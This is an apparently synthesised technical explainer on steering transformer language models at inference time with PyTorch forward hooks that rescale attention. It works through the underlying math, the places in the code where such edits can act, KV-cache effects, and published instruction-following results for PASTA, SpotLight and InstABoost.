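# Using inference-time hooks on transformer attention layers to change model behaviour without altering weights

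## What is a forward hook, and what does attention compute?

A forward hook is a function that a programmer attaches to part of a neural network. It runs each time that part computes, and it can read or replace the part's input or output. In a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, hooks on the attention layers can change how much each piece of text draws on the text before it. This can change the model's answers without altering its stored weights.

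In *Spotlight Your Instructions*, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) gave Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, an open-weight language model, a prompt that combined a list of instructions with a question about investments. One instruction was to use the word "blue", and another was not to discuss investments. Without a hook, the model wrote about Bitcoin and Ethereum. The researchers then reran the same prompt with a hook that raised the share of attention going to the instructions, with a target of one tenth of the total. The answer used the word "blue" and left investments out. With an extreme target, the output became incoherent. The model's files were identical in all three runs.

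### From tokens to attention weights

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for examining and altering the internals of language models, set out the standard notation. An embedding matrix supplies a vector for each token. That vector is the starting point of the residual stream, a running vector for each token position to which every layer adds something. A layer has two blocks: the attention block moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. Leaving out some normalisation steps, one layer takes the stream x and computes

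x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The software turns those scores into probabilities and picks the next token.

Each attention block contains several attention heads, which run in parallel. A head has four matrices of trained numbers: W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. The first three turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much passes between them, and the value is the content that passes. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into tables Q, K and V, the head computes

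A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M)

output = AV

Here d is the number of entries in a query vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing merely because the vectors are long. The entries of QKᵀ / √d are the attention logits. The causal mask M adds zero to a token's logits for itself and earlier tokens, and minus infinity to those for later tokens, so later text cannot affect the token's output. The softmax then exponentiates the masked logits in each row and divides the results by their total, which gives non-negative attention weights that sum to one. The model computes these weights afresh for every prompt and then discards them, whereas the model weights, the trained parameters in the model's files, stay fixed after training.

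The output projection W_O then maps the head's result back to the width of the residual stream, and the block adds up the results of all its heads.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) uses prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model predicts the next token from the vector at the final "by". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head has d = 4 and that only three visible tokens matter to it: "Google", the second "iPhone" and the final "by". The dot products of the query at "by" with the three keys are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output at "by" is therefore 0.67 times the value vector of "Google", plus 0.24 times that of "iPhone", plus 0.09 times its own. W_O maps this mixture,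 and the block adds the result to the residual stream. A function that replaces the three attention weights just before the multiplication by V changes the mixture but leaves the head's learned matrices unchanged.

Increasing a head's attention to a word can make the model less likely to output that word. Queries and keys determine where a head draws information from, while the value and output matrices determine what it does with that information. Ortu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model, on 10,000 prompts that contained a false answer, which scored higher than the true one in 96% of cases. They scaled up the attention weight from the last token to the false word in two heads, changing only two of 33,264 attention values. The true answer then scored higher in 50% of cases, up from 4%, because these two heads lower the score of the word they attend to.

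Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reproduced the main effect but interpreted it differently. The same heads also suppressed the correct word when the prompt stated a true fact, so they seem to suppress copying in general, whether or not the copied word is true. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments on the larger Llama 3.1 8B and found that its heads were much less specialised, so two numbers may not be enough to redirect a newer model.

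### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

A model generates text in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together. In decoding, it produces one token per pass, and the software appends that token to the text before running the model again.

Because the causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones, the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows. The software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. Each decoding pass then computes a query, key and value for only the newest token, and one new row of the table A per head.

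*Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (2024) uses this arrangement to measure which parts of a prompt an answer drew on. Its code first runs the prompt and keeps the keys and values, then runs the answer against them. The memory needed to store attention then grows roughly with the length of the answer times the length of the prompt, rather than with the square of their combined length. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 100, that is about 100,000 numbers per head instead of 1.21 million.

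The cache also affects what a hook does and how long its effect lasts. A hook that changes attention during prefill changes the residual stream, and therefore the keys and values that later layers cache. The model uses those entries for the rest of the answer, even if the hook is removed before decoding starts. A hook that acts only during decoding leaves the prompt's entries unchanged. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) intervenes only during decoding. At each step, it shifts attention in a small set of heads toward the parts of a program that a separate analysis marks as relevant, without changing the model weights, tokenization or decoding algorithm. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) rescales the cached values instead, partly because fused attention kernels, the fast GPU routines common in practice, never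 build the table A.

### What a hook receives and may return

Most research on open models uses PyTorch, an open-source software library. PyTorch's *Modules* (2026) describes a network as nested modules, in which a model contains layers, a layer contains an attention module, and so on down to single matrix multiplications. Every module does its computation in a function named forward(). A programmer can attach two kinds of hook to a module without editing that function.

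| | Forward pre-hook | Forward hook |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | Just before forward() | Just after forward() |
| What it receives | The module and its input | The module, its input and its output |
| What it may return | Nothing, or a new input | Nothing, or a new output |

The rest of the network uses the original value unless the hook returns a replacement. By default, a hook receives only the arguments passed by position, so a programmer who needs a named argument, such as an attention mask, has to request it when attaching the hook. A module can have several hooks. They run in the order the programmer attached them, unless the programmer puts a new one at the front, and each works on the value left by the previous one.

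PyTorch's example uses a layer with three inputs and three outputs. Without hooks, the first output is −0.5059. A pre-hook that adds one to each input changes it to −0.5752, and a forward hook that adds the layer's input to its output changes it again, to −1.0980. Attaching a hook returns a handle, and calling remove() on that handle detaches the hook. After both hooks are removed, the first output is −0.5059 again.

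PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.module* shows that hooks run when a program calls the module in the normal way, but are skipped without warning when the program calls forward() directly. A program can also register global hooks, which apply to every module and are intended only for debugging and measuring performance.

A hook's position determines what it can change in the attention computation. A forward hook on a whole attention module runs after the module has multiplied A by V. It can record the attention weights if the module returns them, but overwriting them then doesn't affect the answer. *Self-Improving is Often Sudden* (2026) used a forward hook to record these weights. For one short prompt and one layer, it captured a table of 1 × 16 × 28 × 28 numbers: one prompt, 16 groups of heads, 28 query tokens and 28 key tokens. To change the weights before the module uses them,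 a programmer has to intervene earlier, for example with a pre-hook that adds numbers to the mask M, or a hook on a smaller module between the softmax and the multiplication by V. A hook can also replace the attention module's final output, but by then the contributions of separate tokens have merged into one vector.

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, use hooks both to read internal values and to replace them. Reading a value shows only that it accompanies a behaviour. Replacing it and running the same prompt again tests whether it contributes to the behaviour. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, compares a normal run with a run that has one known change to a head or another internal object, and with sham runs that follow the same procedure but change nothing. A known weakness of this method, which Ferrara also notes, is that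 other components sometimes compensate when researchers disable one, so a small effect on the output does not prove that the disabled component did not contribute to the behaviour.

### What "without altering weights or architecture" means

A PyTorch model saves its contents through its state_dict, which, according to PyTorch, holds the parameters and the persistent buffers (stored numbers that training does not adjust, such as running averages). The program keeps hooks in separate lists in memory, and the standard state_dict does not copy them. Saving the parameters of a model with a hook attached therefore normally gives the same numbers as saving them without the hook. The hook also leaves the architecture unchanged, in that the list of modules and the code of each forward() function stay the same.

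A model computes a function f(x; θ), where x is the prompt and θ is the model weights. The weight files fix θ, and the model's definition fixes f. With a hook h attached, the program computes a different function, f_h(x; θ), from the same θ. Venkateswaran and Contractor ran their benchmark comparisons with greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so random sampling does not explain the differences they measured.

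A hook can also depend on settings that are not part of the model's files. PASTA, the method described in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023), needs a list of attention heads and a scaling coefficient. The list comes from trial runs that steer one head at a time on sample tasks. A hook can therefore rely on a process that resembles training, even though the model's weights have not changed.

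A hook leaves the model weights unchanged, but its effect need not be small or different in kind from that of a weight edit. Multiplying all of a head's attention weights by the same constant, without renormalising afterwards, has the same effect as multiplying the head's W_O by that constant, which is an ordinary weight edit. Other hooks have no such equivalent. In PASTA, the change depends on which words the user has marked in the prompt, so no fixed edit to W_O can reproduce it for every prompt.

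*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) defines attention steering as transforming the masked attention logits before the usual softmax. PASTA rescales the attention weights after the softmax and then renormalises them, which is equivalent to transforming the logits. Fine-tuning, by contrast, trains the model further and produces new model weights. Prompting changes the input tokens but not the computation. Activation steering changes a token's internal vector directly, as in *GrAInS* (2025), which adds a multiple of a fixed vector at each layer and then restores the original length. Changes to output probabilities, such as a ban on certain words, take effect only after the last layer has finished.

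*Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) sorts the research similarly, into changes during training, rescaling of attention during inference, and vectors added to the residual stream. The last two overlap in their effects. *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (2026) added a vector halfway through a model and compared the attention weights with those of a normal run. The weights were identical to the last bit in the three attention layers before that point and slightly different in the three after it. Adding the vector at the first layer changed the weights in all six, and by much more. Activation steering therefore changes attention indirectly in later layers, and attention steering changes the vectors that those layers receive. The two methods differ in which quantity the hook sets directly.

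## How does rescaling attention change the next token?

A hook can multiply the attention weights on a chosen span of tokens, such as an instruction, by a positive number m. The weights in each row then no longer sum to one. The hook can renormalise them by dividing by their new total, or leave them as they are. Rescaling with renormalisation is equivalent to adding log m to the span's attention logits, so a programmer can edit the logits instead. Rescaling without renormalisation is equivalent to multiplying the span's value vectors by m, so the edit can be made there. Where the programmer makes the edit affects how long it lasts.

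### Rescaling with renormalisation

Take one head and one query token. Let a_j be the attention weight on token j, and let p be the span's share, meaning the sum of a_j over the tokens in the span. The rest of the text holds 1 − p. After the multiplication the span holds mp and the rest still holds 1 − p, so the new total is

D = 1 − p + mp

Dividing every weight by D gives the span's new share:

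p′ = mp / (1 − p + mp)

Tokens inside the span keep their proportions to one another, and so do tokens outside it. The rest of the text now holds (1 − p) / D, and therefore

p′ / (1 − p′) = m × p / (1 − p)

The hook multiplies the span's odds by m, not its share of attention, so the same m changes the share very little when the share is near 0 or 1. With m = 4, the share rises from 0.01 to 0.04, from 0.1 to 0.31, from 0.5 to 0.8, or from 0.9 to 0.97.

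To raise the span's share to a target t, a programmer can solve the odds equation for m, which gives m = t(1 − p) / (p(1 − t)). *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* gives a simpler rule, m = t/p, for SpotLight, the method of Venkateswaran and Contractor. After renormalisation, this rule leaves the share below the target. If the span's share is 0.1 and the target is 0.5, the rule sets m to 5 and produces a share of 0.36, but reaching 0.5 requires m = 9.

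Setting m to zero stops the head from attending to the span and divides the other weights by 1 − p. *Advanced Features*, part of the documentation for nnterp, a library for reading and editing the internals of language models, gives an example that sets one layer's attention to the first token to zero and then divides each row by its sum. The first token's row needs separate treatment because in a causal model that token can attend only to itself, so after this edit its row sums to zero and the division is undefined.

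### The same edit as a constant added to the logits

The softmax computes a_j = exp(s_j) / Z, where s_j is the masked attention logit for token j and Z is the sum of the exponentials in the row. Adding the natural logarithm of m to a logit multiplies its exponential by m, because exp(s_j + log m) = m × exp(s_j). If a hook does this for every token in the span, the row's exponentials sum to mpZ + (1 − p)Z, which is DZ. The softmax then gives each token in the span

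m × exp(s_j) / (DZ) = m × a_j / D

and each token outside it a_j / D. These are the renormalised weights from before. Multiplying by 4 corresponds to adding 1.39 to the logits, and dividing by 4 corresponds to subtracting 1.39. Multiplying by zero corresponds to adding minus infinity, which is what the causal mask does to later tokens.

Adding the same number to every logit in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged, because it multiplies each exponential and their sum by the same factor. Multiplying the span's weights by m therefore has the same effect, after renormalisation, as dividing all the other weights by m. PASTA does the latter. In the example that Zhang and colleagues publish with its code, it divides the weights of unselected tokens by 100 before renormalising. This is equivalent to multiplying the selected tokens' weights by 100, or adding 4.61 to their logits, and would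 raise their share of attention from 0.1 to 0.92 in each steered head.

Enlarging a token's key vector by a factor m multiplies its logit s by m instead of adding to it, so the exponential changes from exp(s) to exp(ms). If the logit is negative, enlarging the key reduces the attention the token receives.

The total D also appears in a theoretical analysis of conflicting text in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. The paper models a layer as a set of rules, some from the instruction and some from the rest of the prompt, that compete to update the model's state. In this model, if n instruction rules and k competing rules apply, and a hook adds B to the logits of the instruction rules, competing text must be stronger by a factor on the order of (n × exp(B) + k) / (n + k) to override the instruction. This factor is D, with p = n / (n + k) and m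 = exp(B). The derivation assumes an idealised layer in which all the applicable rules start with equal attention, so D is only a rough guide to how much harder an instruction becomes to override in a real model.

### A worked example

Let a head give four tokens the attention weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and let a hook multiply the first by 4.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Total |
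|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Rescaled, not renormalised | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Rescaled and renormalised | 0.308 | 0.154 | 0.231 | 0.308 | 1 |

The formula gives the same result for the first token, 4 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.4) = 0.308. Adjusting the logits does too. Logits of −2.30, −1.61, −1.20 and −0.92 would produce the original weights. Adding 1.39 to the first raises it to −0.92, the same as the fourth, so the two tokens end with equal weights.

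Now give the first token the value vector (10, 0) and each of the others (0, 10). The first entry of the head's output then shows what came from the first token, and the second entry shows what came from the rest. The head's output is

- (1, 9) with the original weights
- (4, 9) after rescaling without renormalisation
- (3.08, 6.92) after rescaling with renormalisation

Without renormalisation, the first token contributes more and the others contribute as much as before. Renormalising divides the whole output by 1.3, which cuts the other tokens' contributions by 23% and shortens the output vector without changing its direction. The length matters because the block adds this vector to the outputs of other heads and to the residual stream, and a longer vector has more effect on the sum.

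### Scaling values and scaling whole heads

A head's output is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. In such a sum it makes no difference which of the two factors grows:

a_j × (m v_j) = (m a_j) × v_j

Replacing the first value vector in the example with (40, 0) and keeping the original weights gives (4, 9), the same as rescaling without renormalisation. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* relies on this identity and presents the edit as advantageous because the other tokens' contributions stay the same, whereas a change before the softmax alters all of them.

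The equivalence is limited because a hook on attention weights can use a different factor for every query token and head, while a stored value vector has the same size for every query that uses it. In many current models, several heads also share the same value vector. The reference code in PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention* has an option for such models that repeats each key and value across a group of query heads. Ferrara lists Llama 3.1 8B with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so enlarging one stored value in that model affects four heads.

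Scaling all of a head's attention weights by a constant c, without renormalising, is equivalent to an edit of the model weights because the output projection is linear. With o_h for the output of head h and W_O,h for that head's part of the projection,

W_O,h (c o_h) = (c W_O,h) o_h

Setting the scaling constant c to 0 removes the head's contribution, a standard experiment in interpretability research. Renormalising the weights afterwards cancels any nonzero c, because the span is the whole row and its share of the attention is already 1.

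The worked example shows why rescaling chosen tokens does not reduce to a weight edit of this kind. Suppose a user marks the first token, and the hook multiplies its attention weight by 4 without renormalising. The head's output changes from (1, 9) to (4, 9). If the user marks the second token instead, the output changes to (1, 15). An edited W_O would receive (1, 9) in both cases, and a fixed matrix cannot turn one input into two different results.

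### Where the edit has to happen

In PyTorch's reference code, the attention weights exist only as a local variable inside the attention function. The function returns only the combined output, so a hook on the surrounding module never receives the weights.

Attention functions in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which runs many open-weight models, can return the attention weights alongside the output. The head in the worked example has already produced (1, 9) by the time the weights are returned, so changing the returned 0.1 to 0.4 has no effect.

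| Place of the edit | What a program can do there |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | Add log m to chosen logits, which gives renormalised rescaling |
| Between the softmax and the values | Rescale chosen tokens, with or without renormalisation |
| Value vectors | Rescale chosen tokens without renormalisation |
| Input to the output projection | Scale a whole head, but not single tokens within it |
| Output of the attention module | Replace the combined vector; edits to the returned weights have no effect |

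Editing the mask is the least intrusive method. PASTA does it with a forward pre-hook, and according to Zhang and colleagues the code works with models that add the mask to the product of queries and keys. PyTorch's attention function accepts either a mask of true and false values, which can only admit or exclude a token, or a mask of ordinary numbers, which it adds to the logits. Only the numeric mask can hold log 4. The mask also needs a separate slice for each head if the hook is to treat heads differently. The function raises an error if a program supplies a mask and also turns on automatic causal masking, so the edited mask must include the minus infinities that hide later tokens. If several layers share one mask, the hook must edit a copy, or the changes will accumulate across layers.

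Editing between the softmax and the values gives more freedom but depends more on how the model is coded. The library *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) reaches the attention weights by tracking variables inside the model's own forward computation. This requires the slower "eager" implementation, which builds the full table A, and it can break when a new release of Transformers renames a variable. Ordinary hooks can also fail. Dumas reports that from version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Qwen and Llama models returned a plain tensor (an array of numbers) instead of a tuple, which caused silent errors in many experiments. Code that took the first item of the tuple to get the layer's output would instead get the output for only the first prompt in the batch.

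TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes how that interpretability library instead places small modules inside the computation that return their input unchanged. An ordinary forward hook on one of these modules can replace the value passing through it. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists one such module for the attention scores before the softmax and another for the attention weights after it. For models such as GPT-2, the library computes the attention weights itself and passes them through the second module, so replacing them there affects the output. By contrast, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.attention module*, the library's basic attention wrapper passes the input to Hugging Face's attention code and hooks only that code's input and output. A programmer therefore has to check that an edit at a given point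 changes the model's output. When nnterp loads a model, it runs this kind of check and also checks that the attention weights sum to one, although Dumas notes that such tests can miss subtle errors.

Replacing the attention function gives a program access to every step of the attention computation. The program substitutes a computation instead of attaching something to it, so this is not strictly a forward hook, but the model weights stay the same. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains how to register a custom function under a name and select it for a model, even one already in memory. The function receives the queries, keys, values and mask, and the program can pass it extra arguments, such as the positions of a span. Mask functions are registered separately, and if the programmer does not add one under the same name, Transformers passes no mask to the attention layers. Unless the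 custom function enforces the causal rule itself, tokens in the prompt can then attend to later ones, which changes the model's answers independently of the rescaling.

A hook between the softmax and the values needs the full table A in memory, but an edit to the logits can avoid storing it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* states that both forms of attention steering require the full table, but PyTorch's *FlexAttention* introduces a feature that makes an exception possible for logits. The feature takes a small user-written function, applies it to each logit before the softmax and compiles it into a fused attention kernel. The function receives the logit and the indices of the head, the query token and the key token, so it can add log m wherever the key token belongs to the span, and the kernel never stores the table. A program can change the added numbers between prompts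 without recompiling. PyTorch's *torch.nn.attention.flex_attention* (2024) still classes the feature as a prototype. Rescaling without renormalisation can also avoid storing the table, since a program can enlarge the value vectors before it calls the kernel.

Changing the attention implementation can alter the output slightly even when m is 1. According to PyTorch's documentation, results may differ between kernels because they order floating-point operations differently. Comparing a steered eager run with an unsteered fused run therefore mixes the effect of steering with the effect of changing the implementation. A fair control uses the same implementation and hook, with m set to 1.

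### From one head to the next token

The model scores a candidate word y by comparing the final vector at the last position with a stored vector for y. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, part of that score comes directly from each head. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* uses this decomposition, known as direct logit attribution, which ignores the final normalisation step. Let u_j be the amount that token j would add to the score of y if the head gave it all its attention. The head's direct contribution is the sum of a_j u_j over the visible tokens. Let u_S be the average of u_j inside the span and u_R the average outside it, both weighted by attention. The contribution is then

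p u_S + (1 − p) u_R

Renormalised rescaling replaces p with p′ and leaves both averages as they were, because proportions within each group do not change. The word's score therefore changes by

(p′ − p) × (u_S − u_R)

Without renormalisation, it changes by

(m − 1) × p × u_S

With renormalisation, more attention to the span raises the score of y only if the span contributes more to that score than the text that loses attention. Some heads lower the score of the word they attend to, like the two GPT-2 heads that Ortu and colleagues edited. For these heads u_S is low, and extra attention to the word lowers its score further.

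Rescaling with and without renormalisation can move a word's score in opposite directions. Suppose that u_S is 2, u_R is 5, p is 0.1 and m is 4. Without renormalisation, the score of y rises by 0.6, because the span mildly supports y and now has more weight. With renormalisation, the score falls by 0.62, because the span's extra weight is taken from text that supports y more strongly.

A second softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The worked example now has a vocabulary of two words, whose scores are the two entries of the final vector. The residual stream holds (6, 0) before the head adds its output. W_O leaves the head's vector unchanged, and no other component contributes.

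| | Final vector | Probability of the first word |
|---|---|---|
| No hook | (7, 9) | 12% |
| Rescaled, not renormalised | (10, 9) | 73% |
| Rescaled and renormalised | (9.08, 6.92) | 90% |

The renormalised edit gives the first token a smaller weight than the other edit does, but it has the larger effect here because it also weakens the support for the second word. Under greedy decoding, either edit changes the answer. If the first word had started at 60%, both edits would have raised its probability without changing which word the software picked.

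In a full model, the direct contribution is only part of the effect, because the feed-forward block in the same layer and all later layers also take the altered residual stream as input. When a hook acts in several layers, each later edit multiplies attention weights that earlier edits have already changed, so the total effect is not m raised to the number of layers.

Experiments with activation steering suggest how a change moves through the network. When *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* added its vector halfway through a 24-layer model, the difference from a normal run had a cosine similarity with that vector of 0.62 at the edited layer (1 would mean the same direction), 0.42 five layers later and 0.18 at the last layer. Later layers evidently transformed the change. Such changes can remain detectable, however. Ferrara trained simple classifiers on the internal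 states of two 7-billion-parameter models, and they separated altered runs from sham runs without error on held-out data at every later layer tested. Both experiments edited the residual stream directly. Rescaling a head also adds a difference vector to that stream, so similar behaviour is likely, but that vector depends on the prompt and may spread differently.

### One edit during prefill, or one at every step

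During prefill, a head has one row of attention weights for each prompt token, and the span's position determines which rows a hook can change. If a 1,000-token prompt begins with a 50-token instruction, the first 50 tokens attend only to the instruction, so p is already 1 and renormalised rescaling does not change their rows, but it can change the other 950. If the instruction comes last, the causal mask prevents the 950 earlier tokens from attending to it, so the hook can change only the instruction's own 50 rows. An edit made only during prefill therefore has more ways to influence the answer when the span comes early.

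An edit during prefill changes the cached keys and values only in later layers, because the model computes the edited layer's own keys and values before it applies attention. No layers follow the last one, so an edit there during prefill matters only in the attention row of the final prompt token, which produces the first token of the answer.

A hook that acts only during decoding changes one attention row per head at each step. It usually cannot affect the first token of the answer, because the software takes that token from the prefill output. After that, the hook changes each new token's attention to the span. This alters the residual stream, which in turn changes the keys and values that later layers store for that token.

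| When the hook acts | Cached entries for the prompt | First answer token | Attention during later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill only | Altered in later layers | Can change | Not rescaled, but reads altered entries |
| Decoding only | Same as in a normal run | Same as in a normal run | Rescaled at each step |
| Both | Altered in later layers | Can change | Rescaled, and reads altered entries |

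Removing the hook in the middle of an answer does not undo its effects, even if the software also discards the cache and processes the text again, because the words the model chose under the hook's influence are still in the text and the model continues from them. A hook left in place also affects later prompts. TransformerLens automatically removes hooks attached for a single run or inside a marked block of code, but not hooks attached in other ways.

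For this reason, Ferrara varies how long a hook stays active. After an intervention, the model receives a further question. In one condition, the hook acts again while the model processes the question. In the other, the programmer has already removed the hook, so any remaining effect must come from what the model retained from the earlier computation.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* multiplies the cached values of chosen prompt tokens once, after prefill, and every later query reads the enlarged values. In that layer, this has the same effect as rescaling those tokens' attention weights at every decoding step without renormalising. The program must make the edit only once, because it overwrites the values in memory. A hook that doubled the same cached values on ten successive steps would multiply them by 1,024. Scaling attention weights does not compound in this way,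 because the model recomputes them at each step.

A constant m also has less effect on the span's share as the answer grows. Suppose a head attends equally to all visible tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a 50-token instruction has a share of 0.05, and m = 4 raises it to 0.17. After the model generates another 1,000 tokens, the instruction's share without rescaling is 0.025, and m = 4 raises it only to 0.09. Keeping the share at 0.17 now requires a factor of about 8.2. A hook can do this by recomputing m from the current attention weights at each step. With a fixed logit bias or a single edit to the cached values, the instruction's share declines.

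## How far does rescaling attention change a model's behaviour?

In published experiments, open models follow instructions more often when a hook raises attention to those instructions, but the gain varies widely with the model, the task and the strength of the edit. Three methods increase attention to text that a user has marked. PASTA makes a strong edit in selected heads, SpotLight raises attention to a target share, and InstABoost adds the same constant in every head. ZeroTuning instead rescales attention to the first token of every prompt.

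### PASTA: a strong edit in selected heads

PASTA, published in 2023, reduces attention to everything outside the marked span. If the span's share of a head's attention is p, the new attention weights are

a′_j = a_j / C for tokens in the span

a′_j = α a_j / C for all other tokens

with C = p + α(1 − p). Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.01, as in the code example described earlier. When they made this edit in all the heads of LLaMA-7B, the model did worse on one task than with no steering at all. Steering single heads gave widely varying results.

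They therefore choose the heads from trial runs on four tasks. For each task, they steer one head at a time and measure the model's score on about 1,000 training examples. They then rank the heads for each task and keep only those in the top k on every task. For LLaMA-7B, which has 1,024 heads, setting k to 300, 400 or 500 left 25, 53 or 86 heads. The search requires about four million answers from the model, but it only has to be run once per model.

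In two of the tasks, the model must follow an instruction, either to give a person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format, or to replace "she" and "he" with "they". In a third, the prompt contains an outdated fact and a current one, and the user marks the current one. In the last, the model must work out a person's occupation from a biography whose first sentence the user has marked. The table gives average scores out of 100 for LLaMA-7B and for GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters.

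| | LLaMA-7B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 67.29 | 44.96 |
| Asterisks around the marked text | 49.38 | 40.63 |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 73.45 | 59.65 |
| PASTA, test task left out of head selection | 85.89 | 77.80 |
| PASTA, test task included (multi-task version) | 95.46 | 85.22 |

The multi-task version raises LLaMA-7B's score by 28 points, but about a third of that gain depends on having labelled examples of the task it is tested on. For a new task, the score of 85.89 is the better guide. On the two instruction tasks, rephrasing the instruction raised the two models' average score from 47.9 to 67.1 without any hook. Adding PASTA to the rephrased instruction raised the average to 86.9.

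### SpotLight: an adjustable edit in every head

SpotLight measures the span's share p separately for each head and query token. If p is below a target t, it adds log(t/p) to the span's attention logits, and otherwise it changes nothing. The new share is

p′ = t / (1 + t − p)

The rescaled attention share falls short of the target. With a target of 0.3, for example, a share of 0.1 becomes 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25. Venkateswaran and Contractor prove that the new share always lies between t / (1 + t) and t, where t is the target. Their main experiments use a target of 0.1, which puts the new share between 0.091 and 0.1, so the shortfall is negligible. With a target of 1, however, a share of 0.1 would rise only to 0.53.

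The SpotLight paper also tested scaling attention weights directly to match the target, and performance at high targets fell much more than with SpotLight. The paper attributes this to abrupt changes in attention. But scaling the weights after softmax and renormalising them is equivalent to adding a bias before softmax, as SpotLight does, so where the edit is made cannot by itself explain the difference. If direct scaling reached the target and SpotLight fell short, the two methods applied different strengths at the same setting.

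The researchers tested seven instruction-tuned models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. IFEval consists of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. The researchers had another model rewrite these prompts so that the instructions formed a separate block. ManyIFEval gives ten such instructions at once. HotpotQA asks questions about ten paragraphs, only two of which contain the relevant facts. These are the average scores over the seven models:

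| Test | No steering | PASTA | SpotLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all instructions followed | 43% | 44% | 51% |
| ManyIFEval, all ten instructions followed | 17% | 18% | 23% |
| HotpotQA, exact answer | 50% | 52% | 55% |

SpotLight improved IFEval and HotpotQA scores for every model, but the models still followed all ten instructions in fewer than a quarter of cases. In HotpotQA, the supporting facts were marked for the model, so that result applies only to users who already know which sentences matter.

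Between the first and last turns of five-turn conversations, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% without steering and 9.3% with SpotLight. Repeating the instructions at every turn limited the fall to about 5% in the two models where the researchers tried it, although SpotLight's accuracy was higher. On another benchmark, ComplexBench, SpotLight helped most with formats and templates but did not improve scores for qualities such as helpfulness.

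PASTA's gain of one point on IFEval is far smaller than the gains in the 2023 experiments. The two results are compatible because the newer models had already learned to follow instructions during training and the tasks were different. The earlier jump from 67 to 95 is therefore a poor guide to what PASTA would do for a newer model.

The results for the two methods also seem to conflict on where to intervene. PASTA did badly when it steered every head, whereas SpotLight did better when applied to every head than to a single head or layer. This is probably because PASTA makes a much stronger change. If a span has 0.02 of the attention, PASTA raises its share to 0.67, while SpotLight with a target of 0.1 raises it to 0.09, which leaves most of the attention on the rest of the prompt even when every head is changed.

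### InstABoost: the same constant everywhere

InstABoost adds a constant B to the attention logits of every instruction token, in all heads and layers:

s′_j = s_j + B for instruction tokens

s′_j = s_j for all other tokens

This multiplies the instruction's odds by exp(B), which the researchers tuned between 1 and 20 for each task. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* derives the method from the theory of competing rules mentioned earlier, which treats a layer as a simple reasoning system.

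The system's state is a list of facts, each marked 0 or 1. A rule has a condition and a consequence, such as "if A is true, B is true". At each step, every rule whose condition holds adds its consequence to the state, in proportion to the attention it receives. Suppose that n instruction rules and k rules from other text apply, and let

T = n × exp(B) + k

Each instruction rule then has a weight of μ × exp(B) / T, and each competing rule has a weight of μ / T, where μ is a fixed scale. After the additions, the system rounds each fact to 0 if its value is at most 1/3 and to 1 if it is at least 2/3.

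Now suppose that a competing rule tries to erase a true fact by contributing −c to it. The fact's value is then at least 1 − cμ/T − ε, where ε is an upper limit on the effect of stray attention to rules that do not apply. The fact rounds to 0 only if this value falls to 1/3, so erasing it requires

c ≥ (2/3 − ε) × T / μ

The strength that competing text needs grows in proportion to T, which explains the factor in the previous section. With two instruction rules, eight competing rules and exp(B) = 5, the boost raises T from 10 to 18, so competing text has to be 1.8 times as strong. With 98 competing rules, T rises only from 100 to 108, so the factor is 1.08. The system also stores its earlier states as rules that always apply, so k grows at every step and the protection weakens as the answer gets longer.

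The same bound applies when competing text is meant to insert a fact that the instructions do not support, but not when it is meant to cancel an instruction before the instruction takes effect. In the second case, the requirement is c ≥ exp(B) − (1/3 + ε) × T / μ, which grows with B only if μ is greater than about n/3.

The proofs assume that all applicable rules start with equal logits, that the logits of all other rules are lower by at least some gap, and that B is smaller than this gap. They also cover only simple if-then rules. Real models need not satisfy these assumptions, so the bounds guarantee nothing about a deployed model. In a model trained on artificial logic problems, however, a larger B made misleading text less effective. Accuracy on ordinary problems fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% as B rose from 0 to 2.5.

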